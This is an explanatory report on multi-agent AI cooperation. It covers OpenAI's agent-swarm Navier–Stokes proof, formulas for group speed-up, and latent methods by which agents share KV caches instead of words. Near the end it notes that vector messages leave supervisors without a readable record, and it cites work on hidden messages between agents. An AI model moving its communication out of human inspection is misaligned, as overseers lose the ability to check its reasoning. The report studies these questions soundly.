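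Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and that those used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

### Verification and credit

The check in Lean makes a gap in the argument very unlikely. As in the Equational Theories Project, people still have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. In the days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that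 he was thrilled to see it solved. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

The rumour that set off the effort turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, the two published a proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth outside force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI recognises that they were first on this problem. OpenAI's own Euler result differs in that it involves no outside force.

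Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a line of research it learned about from their work, and whether their private material in Codex had played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge from the authorship because of his employer. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

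The published evidence isn't enough to settle this dispute. But according to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The 10,000 agents therefore started from years of other people's mathematics rather than working out the whole approach in 88 hours. They could use that mathematics because it was written down.

### How much the group contributed

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, credited the success mainly to the very powerful model OpenAI had trained. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried a smaller group because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

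Brown is well placed to judge, but a percentage of credit is hard to interpret. If a weaker model would have failed with any number of agents, and this model would have failed alone, then the model and the group were both necessary. OpenAI could learn more by giving the same model the same prompts and varying only the number of agents. The closest thing to that comparison so far is the Euler result, which used a hundredth as many agents. It shows that the model could solve a hard problem of a similar kind in a much smaller group, but not that a group that size could have solved this one.

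The model is also difficult to separate from the group because cooperation is partly a skill that a model learns. Brown says that earlier models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. This may be partly why the pairs in CooperBench did so badly. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* had predicted a shift of this kind in August 2025, when programmers usually coordinated agents by assigning them fixed roles. During a test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves without anyone asking them to.

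### How much faster a group finishes

A common formula in economics describes how much time a group saves:

speed-up = n^λ

Here n is the number of agents, and λ is the parallel exponent. If λ is 1, 100 agents finish 100 times as fast as one, and if λ is 0, extra agents make no difference. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that this is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams.

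Suppose λ is 0.6. Since 100^0.6 is about 15.8, a group of 100 agents finishes about 16 times as fast as a single agent. A job that takes one agent 160 hours would take the group about 10 hours, but that adds up to roughly 1,000 hours of agents' time, or about 6.3 times as much work (100/15.8). In general, n agents do n^(1−λ) times as much total work as one agent.

| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.6 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Total work, λ = 0.6 |
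|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 | 40 |

If λ was 0.6 in the Navier–Stokes effort, one agent would have needed 251 times 88 hours, or about two and a half years, and a group of 1,000 would have needed about two weeks. One agent would have needed a year if λ was 0.5, and more than six years if it was 0.7. These figures are only illustrations, because Ord estimated λ for a different model and not all the agents worked on Navier–Stokes from the beginning. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula also sets no limit on the speedup from adding agents, so it may be too optimistic about very large groups.

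More importantly, the formula measures only how much sooner a group would solve a problem that one agent would eventually solve alone. If the single agent would never finish, no value of λ can describe the advantage of a group that succeeds. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have had in mind a case where a single copy of the model would probably have found the proof given enough time. If so, the group was still useful, since few people would wait two and a half years for an answer they could have in four days, but it did not solve a problem that was beyond its members.

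Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that large groups mostly save time. Going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, according to Understanding AI, which cites the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

### A game that only the team finished

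*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, reports a case in which extra time was not enough. It compares teams with the same number of agents working separately, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, then clear between six and ten levels.

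All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could take the same number of actions. Agents in a team had no leader or assigned roles, but they shared a log and a record of results. Each team member had to choose a different approach at the start and post its findings with evidence. Members were supposed to adopt a teammate's approach only if its results were clearly better, and even then to keep some variation of their own.

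| Agents | Working separately: at least one solved the game | Working as a team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |

These are averages over 25 games. It took 13 separate agents to match a team of three, and 33 to match a team of five.

In one game, LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded in 65 percent of theirs. Luck can't explain the difference. For at least one of five separate agents to succeed 65 percent of the time, each would need a 19 percent chance of success, and the probability of 64 failures in a row would then be less than one in half a million. When Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times as many actions, to match the team's total, it still cleared each level in at most 10 percent of trials. Γ, Fan and colleagues' measure of cooperation, was therefore well above 1.

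The result depended on how much each agent could do. When five agents had to share the actions normally allowed to one, they did worse than a single agent. Across all the games, separate agents were also ahead of the teams early on, before the benefits of coordination had made up for the effort it took.

LP85 is a single game, and the researchers chose it for the extra tests because teams had done well at it. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games even once. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on this benchmark. So one agent running on Sonnet 4.6 could not solve LP85, but a team could, and so could one agent running on a better model.

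### How teammates built on each other's ideas

Park and colleagues traced how a team improved at another task, writing a program that packs pieces made of small squares, like those in Tetris, into the smallest possible rectangle. The first agent in the best team noticed that placing pieces as low as possible left holes that no later piece could fill. It proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own version was too slow to help much. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to compare every rotation of a piece. A third counted the walls of the rectangle as occupied squares too, so that pieces would fit into corners.

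This team of three scored 0.945 after three hours, where 1 would mean no wasted space. The best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883. The comparison is fair in terms of resources because the 20 teams of three also had 60 agents in total. The team's result is also good evidence that a shared language helps, since the second agent used an idea it had only read about in a message.

In a third task, four agents on GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the smallest known version written by a human was 2,461 bytes.

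All these tasks gave the agents a way to tell whether an idea was an improvement, much as tests did in Carlini's compiler project. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks whose feedback doesn't reliably show which partial solution is better, a team of two agents did no better than two working separately. Without reliable feedback, agents may give up a good solution for a worse one.

Park and colleagues cite a December 2025 study by Kim and colleagues as showing that groups of agents clearly help when a task splits into parts that they can do in parallel. The packing team went beyond this, because its members took turns improving one method instead of each taking a part of the problem. Their improvements accumulated in just three hours.

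### One large team or many small ones

Park and colleagues tested teams of at most five agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to 100 on tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics processors and writing formal proofs. The agents ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours, and those in a team shared a forum. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

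The researchers ran teams of 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. On two of the tasks, even the best of 100 agents working alone did better than the team of 100.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the expected best of N attempts is

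μ + a_N·σ,

where a_N is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. Working in a team raises the average, while making more attempts gives luck more chances. In a task about sorting the points of a network into categories, the two effects were:

| How 100 agents worked | Average score | Spread | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 |
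| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 |

A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is its average. It would need an average above 92.1 to beat ten small teams. The formula predicted that the small teams would beat the separate agents by 13 percent on this task, and the actual gap was 17 percent. The formula was less accurate when the distribution of scores was far from a bell curve, but for 9 of the 12 tasks it correctly predicted whether small teams would win.

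Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found people and language models tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring others, which could make large groups do worse. OpenAI may have reduced this danger by giving its groups different statements to prove and encouraging them to try different approaches. But the group that succeeded was alone a hundred times larger than the largest team Wang and colleagues studied. Perhaps OpenAI's agents cooperate much better because of their training, or perhaps most of them were unnecessary.

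In the network task, adding a second agent helped more than doubling one agent's working time. One agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours cost the same as one agent working for twelve, and scored 5.4 points more than one agent did in six. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams added little on tasks that were easy for the model but still clearly helped on the hard ones.

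In another experiment, described in Bug's Croatian article *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard found that the best group size was only 16. Each agent saw a small part of a national flag and had to guess the country. The agents passed their guesses to each other until at least 85 percent had agreed for three rounds or time ran out. Groups of fewer than 16 didn't gather enough evidence, while larger groups split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses.

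A single agent could not have solved this task reliably from its own part of the flag, so the game does show that pooling knowledge helps. But the figure of 16 probably reflects the game more than AI agents in general. Every agent had to join in one decision, whereas a team writing a proof needs only one member to find the missing step, as long as the others can check it.

### Will the gains level off?

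The futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents mostly buys speed and does much less to solve harder problems. He distinguishes several patterns of diminishing returns:

| Pattern | What more output costs |
|---|---|
| Output grows in step with input | Twice the input doubles the output |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | 4 times the input doubles the output |
| Power law with exponent 0.2 | 32 times the input doubles the output |
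| Power law with exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times the input doubles the output |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount |
| Weaker than logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before |

Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams fits the last two rows. This is compatible with Ord's estimates, which correspond to exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, because Ord was measuring speed and Naam is talking about the quality of results. Even if the speed-up follows a power law, the score may rise only logarithmically. Suppose an agent gains five points on a test whenever it works ten times as long. If λ is 0.6, 100 agents do as well as one agent working about 16 times as long, so they gain 6 points. A group of 10,000 gains 12.

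Naam mainly disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers working in parallel could make AI improve at an ever faster rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defends this idea. Its analysis suggests that the research effort needed to improve AI software grows more slowly than the software improves, so each advance would make the next one come sooner. Naam objects that such models assume too much about what extra researchers would achieve. He cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's values of λ, doubling the number of agents makes work go only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because "effective" labour can also increase when each researcher gets better.

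Naam also points out that OpenAI increased its token use per researcher 124-fold while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This suggests that much of the extra activity produced little, but experiments also require computing power, and their number doesn't measure their quality.

The small teams that Wang and colleagues recommend would only delay the problem. In their formula, increasing the number of teams from ten to 1,000 raises a_N only from 1.54 to 3.24, so a hundred times as many agents add less than two spreads to the expected best score. Naam's case is therefore strong for today's agents on tasks with a gradual score, but weaker for a problem like Navier–Stokes, where an almost complete proof is worth far less than a complete one and a small improvement in the search could determine whether the proof is completed.

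Better training could also change Naam's conclusion, which he accepts depends on how well agents can divide up problems. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that forecasts about research in general have to consider how quickly people get better at using many researchers at once, as well as how much research effort is available. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the advantage of communicating grew with team size, from 4.3 separate agents per team member in teams of three to 6.6 in teams of five. If it kept growing in much larger teams, Naam would be wrong. But two team sizes can't establish a trend, and the researchers expect that returns may diminish beyond five.

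Faster work can also lead to greater ability over time. If a group of agents finds better ways to train AI, the next model will be smarter, even though the agents themselves stay the same. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration of AI research soon, though he has not ruled out a threefold one. With λ at 0.6, a threefold speed-up would take about six times as many agents, and a hundredfold speed-up would take more than 2,000 times as many. Even then, the agents would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and Forethought accepts that a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once.

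## AI agents that exchange internal states instead of words

The agents that wrote a C compiler and those that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem coordinated through written language. A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and only turns the result into a word at the end of each step. Some researchers have built agents that send each other these vectors instead of words. If these agents cooperate as well as agents that write, the messages don't have to be symbolic, which would be evidence against the language claim.

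### What a model leaves out when it writes a word

A model turns each token it reads into a vector and processes it in a stack of layers. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token, but only one token goes into the text, so a reader never sees the probabilities. Suppose a model gives a parcel a 55 percent chance of arriving on Tuesday and a 45 percent chance of arriving on Wednesday. If it writes "Tuesday", another agent can't tell that Wednesday was almost as likely. The model could add this to the text, but every extra token requires another pass through all the layers.

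*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this detour through text the "language bottleneck". CIPHER, a 2023 method that *HyLaT* (2026) uses for comparison, was an early way to avoid it. CIPHER sends the average of the vectors for all possible words, weighted by their probabilities, so the agent receiving the parcel message would get a blend of "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

Newer methods often send the model's KV cache, which stores the data it uses for attention. For every token, each layer computes vectors called keys and values. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and then combines their values. The cache saves the model from computing these vectors again, and works as a short-term memory of everything the model has read.

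Text doesn't always lose information, because a model computes its cache from the text and its fixed weights, so a copy of the model that reads the same text can rebuild the same cache. Information is lost when the sender condenses a long document into a few sentences, or when the receiver is a different model that would have understood the document differently.

### Room for 65,536 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so 17 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. A vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. A full cache is larger still, at 144 kibibytes per token for the model Qwen3-8B, according to Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*.

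| What the sender passes on | Room in bits | Tokens with the same room |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 16.6 | 1 |
| One vector | 65,536 | about 3,900 |
| The full cache for one token | 1,179,648 | about 71,000 |

These figures are upper bounds on how much information could fit, and most of that capacity holds nothing new. A document of 1,000 tokens contains at most 16,600 bits, but its cache in Qwen3-8B takes up 1.2 billion bits, all of which a copy of the model could compute from the document. Many different vectors also lead the receiver to the same answer, so the differences between them carry no information for it.

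How much of a cache a receiver needs depends on what the receiver has already read. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, divided a cache into 288 groups of numbers and set many of them to zero. On school mathematics problems, a receiver that had also read the question got 88.3 percent right with 10 of the groups and 91.7 percent with all of them. A receiver that hadn't read the question still did badly with 150 groups.

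The vectors a model caches for one piece of text can also hold useful information from the text before it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had a model read some worked examples and then a question, and deleted the part of the cache that covered the examples, leaving only the vectors for the question. The model answered 62.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 percent when it had never seen the examples.

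### Cache-to-Cache: a trained converter between two models

Fu and colleagues' own method connects two different models, a sender and a receiver:

1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. Software matches up their tokens, because two models may split the same sentence differently. It also matches their layers, starting from the last.
3. A converter, which is a separate neural network, takes both caches and computes a correction to the receiver's. For each layer, a learned switch determines whether to apply the correction.
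4. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache.

The researchers trained each converter on 500,000 general examples and left the two language models unchanged. In the text-based comparison, the sender wrote an analysis of the question and the receiver read it before answering. The table shows results for two very small models, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

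| Multiple-choice test | Receiver alone | With text | With Cache-to-Cache | Seconds, text | Seconds, Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 35.5% | 41.0% | 42.9% | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 39.2% | 44.0% | 52.6% | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 41.0% | 49.5% | 54.5% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Knowledge in Chinese (C-Eval) | 32.0% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 1.51 | 0.34 |

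With three different senders, the method beat text by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points on average. It was also faster because the sender wrote nothing. In one test, writing an 80-token analysis took 1.3 seconds, while converting the cache took 0.09 seconds.

The comparison favours the converter, which was trained on half a million examples, while the text-based pair was given none. The converter for this pair also has 478 million adjustable numbers, nearly as many as either of the models it connects. Most of the gain doesn't depend on using two different models. When Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver, it averaged 46.4 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for the two different models and 37.0 percent for the receiver alone. So about nine of the eleven points gained remained even when the sender contained no information that the receiver lacked.

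### LatentMAS: copies that share working memory

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoided training altogether by using copies of a single model. In one version of their system, LatentMAS, four agents called planner, critic, refiner and solver work in sequence:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which are in English.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input. A fixed matrix, computed once from the model's own numbers, first adjusts the vector to resemble the inputs the model is used to. The planner repeats this up to 80 times.
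3. The software places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's, as if the critic had read and thought everything that the planner had.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn, and the solver writes the answer in words.

Zou and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, mainly with Qwen3 models of three sizes. In the text-based comparison, agents with the same roles passed on their written reasoning. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

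| Test | One agent | Four agents, text | LatentMAS | Seconds per run: one agent / text / LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 449 / 1,739 / 543 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 476 / 1,923 / 928 |
| Short programs (MBPP+) | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 1,064 / 3,628 / 1,275 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 421 / 2,808 / 688 |
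| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 813 / 5,771 / 854 |

The clearest benefit is speed. LatentMAS was on average about four times as fast as the text-based agents, though usually slower than a single agent. The gain in accuracy over text is small. Zou and colleagues put it at 2.8 percent for agents working in sequence, but the results they list for the Qwen3 models show an average gain of about 1.5 percentage points. On the 30-problem competition test, the listed results differ by one problem.

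LatentMAS also wrote 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens than the text-based agents. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) points out that token counts leave out some of the computing that goes into the vectors, so this figure overstates the saving in computation. Zou and colleagues calculate that one vector from Qwen3-8B can in theory express as much as 377 tokens. But accuracy stopped improving after 40 to 80 vectors, and the solver still wrote about 9,000 tokens on the competition problems. Much of the reasoning may therefore still have taken place in words.

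### Do the agents use what they receive?

Better scores don't prove that the agents communicated. Two studies in 2026 tested LatentMAS by giving the receiver a cache that the sender had built for a different question. Lowe and colleagues had tested invented codes in much the same way, by scrambling the messages.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) found in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that giving the receiver a cache from a different question made almost no difference on ordinary test questions. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy in school mathematics was 93.7 percent with either cache. On the medical questions, the wrong cache lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The receiver evidently needed a cache that looked normal, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. The receiver could read the question itself, so it may have needed no help.

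Cheng and colleagues then gave the sender facts that the receiver could not know, such as which of four made-up names went with the made-up word "zevrlel". The receiver saw only the question and had to choose among the four names. The researchers ran the same test on Cache-to-Cache and on KVComm, a method that shares the cache of selected layers only.

| Method | Correct when the sender had the relevant facts | Correct when it had irrelevant facts |
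|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24% |
| KVComm | 32% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 21% |

LatentMAS passed on the facts perfectly in this test, where guessing would give 25 percent. When the receiver got another question's cache, it usually gave the answer that fitted that cache. The Cache-to-Cache converter passed on nothing that the test could detect. Fu and colleagues built it for models that both read the question, so this result doesn't invalidate their scores, but it does make it less likely that the scores came from the receiver learning what the sender knew.

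Zhang and Emu (2026) found more mixed results in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. On competition mathematics, messages from LatentMAS raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. Messages about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so a little under half of the gain depended on the content. With Qwen3-8B, 8.1 of the 10 points gained remained when the message was about a different problem. These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the shares are uncertain. Neither study ran the same swap with written messages, and their content may matter just as little on such questions.

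Training can also account for gains that seem to come from better communication. In *Learning to Communicate* (2026), a system whose agents learn to exchange caches scored 76.7 percent on AIME 2024, the same as a text-based system trained on the same data.

### Sending parts of long documents

Exchanging vectors should help most when each agent knows something the others don't. Rossi and colleagues tested this by giving three agents different Wikipedia pages, totaling at least 120,000 tokens, and having a fourth answer a question from what they sent. Sending full caches didn't work because together they left the fourth agent too little room in its context window to answer. Their method, CacheBack, sends the question to the three readers and passes on only the parts of the pages that get the most attention when the model processes the question.

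With Qwen3-8B, keeping a quarter of the material raised accuracy from 40.7 percent with written reports to 55.3 percent, and cut the median time from 612 to 192 seconds. Three other model families also scored 7 to 21 points higher than with reports. The test had only 50 questions, but the improvement is much larger than LatentMAS's.

It is less clear that the vectors explain the advantage. Rossi and colleagues note that the readers could send the selected words themselves, which would make the messages about 75 times smaller. Only the vectors that the agents generate while thinking could not be replaced with words. The advantage may therefore come largely from sending well-chosen excerpts instead of the summaries that the other agents sent, which people can also do in ordinary text.

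### Why different models need a translation

Copies of a model can use each other's vectors because the copies have the same weights, so each position in a vector plays the same role in every copy. The agents don't have to negotiate this code or learn it from each other.

Separately trained models usually represent the same information differently. Suppose one model uses the first number in a vector for how animal-like a thing is and the second for how plural it is, while another model uses them the other way round. The first model's vector for "oaks" might be (0.1, 0.9), which would represent a single animal in the second model. Real models spread each feature over many numbers, so the mismatch is harder to see and undo. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) adds that the models may differ in their number of layers and the size and layout of their caches.

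A converter can work only if the two models represent things in related ways, and some evidence suggests they do. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that models become more alike as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. They measured how much two models agree on which items are most similar to a given item. Agreement between text and image models rose with ability, but only to about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong. Rishi Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that a network could learn to translate between two models' vectors for whole texts without ever seeing the same text encoded by both, which would hardly be possible if the two sets of vectors had nothing in common.

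The results for caches are similar, but limited. When Fu and colleagues plotted the caches of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the two lay far apart, although the models belong to the same family. A small network could move the larger model's cache into the region the smaller model uses, but the converted cache filled only part of that region. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that mixing the caches of some Qwen3 models of different sizes improves the receiver's answers without a converter. This requires caches of the same dimensions, and the experiments included no unrelated models.

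Chen and colleagues connected unrelated models. They trained a converter to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have built if it had read the text itself, then trained it further on the receiver's answers. Between Qwen3 models, the converter outperformed both sending text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons in which only the sender had read the question. When a Mistral model was the sender and a Qwen model the receiver, it also outperformed sending text on the three kinds of question used in training.

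Such converters are hard to extend to large groups. If every model needs a converter to every other, ten different models need 10 × 9 = 90 converters. With a common code, they would need only 20, because each model would need one converter into the code and one out of it. But the models would then need an agreed standard for what the numbers mean, so the vectors would get their meaning from convention, as words do.

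### Can vectors replace language?

LatentMAS passed on new facts involving made-up names perfectly without the sender writing a word, so a message between agents doesn't have to consist of symbols. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, goes further, claiming that vectors let researchers identify the thoughts that agents share, an ability it says text "fundamentally lacks".

The opposing view is that the vectors work only because the models first learned human language. A model acquires its internal code by predicting text, so it already contains distinctions that people have put into words. LatentMAS depends directly on this learned language. Its matrix moves each vector towards the vectors for ordinary tokens, which raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. Zou and colleagues also found that the vectors for the agents' unspoken steps lie in nearly the same region as those for written answers.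 The questions, roles and final answers were all in words.

The two views are partly about different things, since agents may need language to acquire a rich internal code but not for every exchange that uses it. For example, a person who learned arithmetic through language can follow a calculation on an abacus in silence. To show that language isn't needed at all, researchers would have to get comparable cooperation from models never trained on text. The networks that invented codes from scratch came closest to this, but they succeeded only at simple games.

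The experiments also provide little evidence about large-scale cooperation, because they involved two to four agents in roles that people had assigned in advance. Flexibility is another open problem. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studied models that draft a whole text at once and then refine it. Swapping their hidden messages changed the receiver's answer, so the messages carried information. But each channel was trained for one task, and using it for another had no detectable benefit. Readers of a compositional language can understand new sentences without retraining.

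*System 0/1/2/3* (Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why large groups might need symbols in particular. The link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, so a society can keep changing its words as its needs change, and the paper argues that this lets people achieve together what nobody could alone. Two agents that communicate in writing can agree on a new term within one conversation, even if they run on different models. But changing what the numbers in a vector mean usually requires retraining a model or a converter.

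### What text still does better

A written note remains useful when the agents change. Carlini's agents could have handed their notes to a newer model or a human programmer, but a stored cache is of no direct use to either. Text also takes up less space. A 1,000-token note is a few kilobytes, while its cache in Qwen3-8B is about 140 megabytes. Many commercial models are available only as online services that don't expose their caches, so text may be the only way to connect them.

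Agents can also quote a text and check it piece by piece. A reviewer can object to the third sentence of a report, and Lean can check each step of a proof, but a claim inside a cache must be turned into words before anyone can test it. A quoted sentence stays the same however many agents pass it on, while each conversion between different models may distort a vector slightly. When agents exchange vectors, the people supervising them also lose a record they can read directly. LatentMAS can translate its vectors into text for inspection, but the translation may leave out something that affected the answer.

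*HyLaT* proposes a protocol that lets agents communicate in both text and vectors. Copies of one model could, for example, use vectors to share their working memory and text for the decisions and results that other agents will need later.

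## A group of AI agents compared with one general intelligence

In LatentMAS, four copies of a model hand their whole working memory from one to the next, which makes it hard to say whether they are a group or one system working in stages. The difference matters for predictions about AI. If one generally intelligent system could do everything a group can, groups of agents might be a temporary way around the limits of today's models.

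### One agent that plays every part

In principle, a single agent can always replace a group. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 on what are now called Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. A universal Turing machine, as Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, defines it, can simulate any other Turing machine if it first receives the right program. An ordinary computer can do the same if it has enough memory. To replace a group, it would:

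1. Store the current state of every member, which for an AI agent is mainly the text in its context window, and every message that has not yet arrived.
2. Load the first member's state, carry out that member's next step, and save the new state and any messages.
3. Do the same for each of the other members, then return to the first.

Each simulated member takes the same steps as it would have in the group, so the computer reaches the same answer. The argument extends to people and ants if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this a widely accepted conjecture, though the physicist Roger Penrose and others have questioned it.

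But the computer would also reproduce the group's roles, messages and checks. So the members don't need separate machines, though they may still need to cooperate.

It also leaves out time. If all of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for the full 88 hours, one agent repeating all their steps would need 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. An agent choosing its own steps might need far less time, because it could skip work that several of the 10,000 had duplicated.

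Memory is a similar problem. A disk can hold the texts of a hundred agents, but a language model may not be able to fit them all into its context window. If it reads them one at a time, it has to rely on notes to connect them, just as the group's members would rely on messages.

The single agent also has to start with everything the members know, so it faces the same problem as Hayek's central planner. Some owners of this knowledge may refuse to share it. A hospital might let its own agent answer questions about patient records but never release the records themselves.

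Independent checking is harder for one agent to simulate. An agent can review its own proof, but if it misunderstood a definition while writing the proof, it will probably misunderstand it again while reviewing. A second copy of the same model has much the same weakness. A different model or a proof checker such as Lean is more useful because it fails in different ways. One computer could also run these, but people who don't trust that computer need a check it doesn't control.

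### What a fair comparison looks like

Halmes asks whether a group can be significantly more intelligent than its most intelligent member. Comparing the group with that member shows whether the others were worth including. A test of whether cooperation itself helps has to give the group and the single agent equal computing power, as Fan and colleagues' ratio Γ does. Someone with a deadline may care more about how the two compare when given equal time.

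*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares groups at equal computation by counting the tokens a group writes and calculating how many independent agents could run on the same number. The group then has to beat three baselines in turn: one agent, a majority vote among the independent agents, and pass@n, which counts a question as solved if at least one of the n independent agents gets it right.

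If p is the chance that one agent answers a given question correctly, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of four independent answers is correct is about 76 percent. Pass@n is the average of this chance, for n answers, over all the questions. No method of choosing among independent answers can do better, so a group that beats pass@n must have found correct answers through its members' exchanges. The standard is demanding because reaching 76 percent by choosing one of the four answers would require always recognising a correct one.

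He and colleagues tested groups of four agents running on Qwen3.8-27B. These are some of the results:

| What each agent could see | How the group worked | Group correct | Pass@n at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole of a difficult science question | Two rounds of debate | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| Some of the facts needed for a decision | Two rounds of debate | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Some of the facts needed for a decision | Agents forwarded their facts | 95.9% | 64.9% |
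| Documents too long for one agent to read in full | Agents organised themselves | 20.0% | 17.4% |
| Documents too long for one agent to read in full | Three agents divided the reading and a fourth combined their findings | 93.0% | 17.1% |

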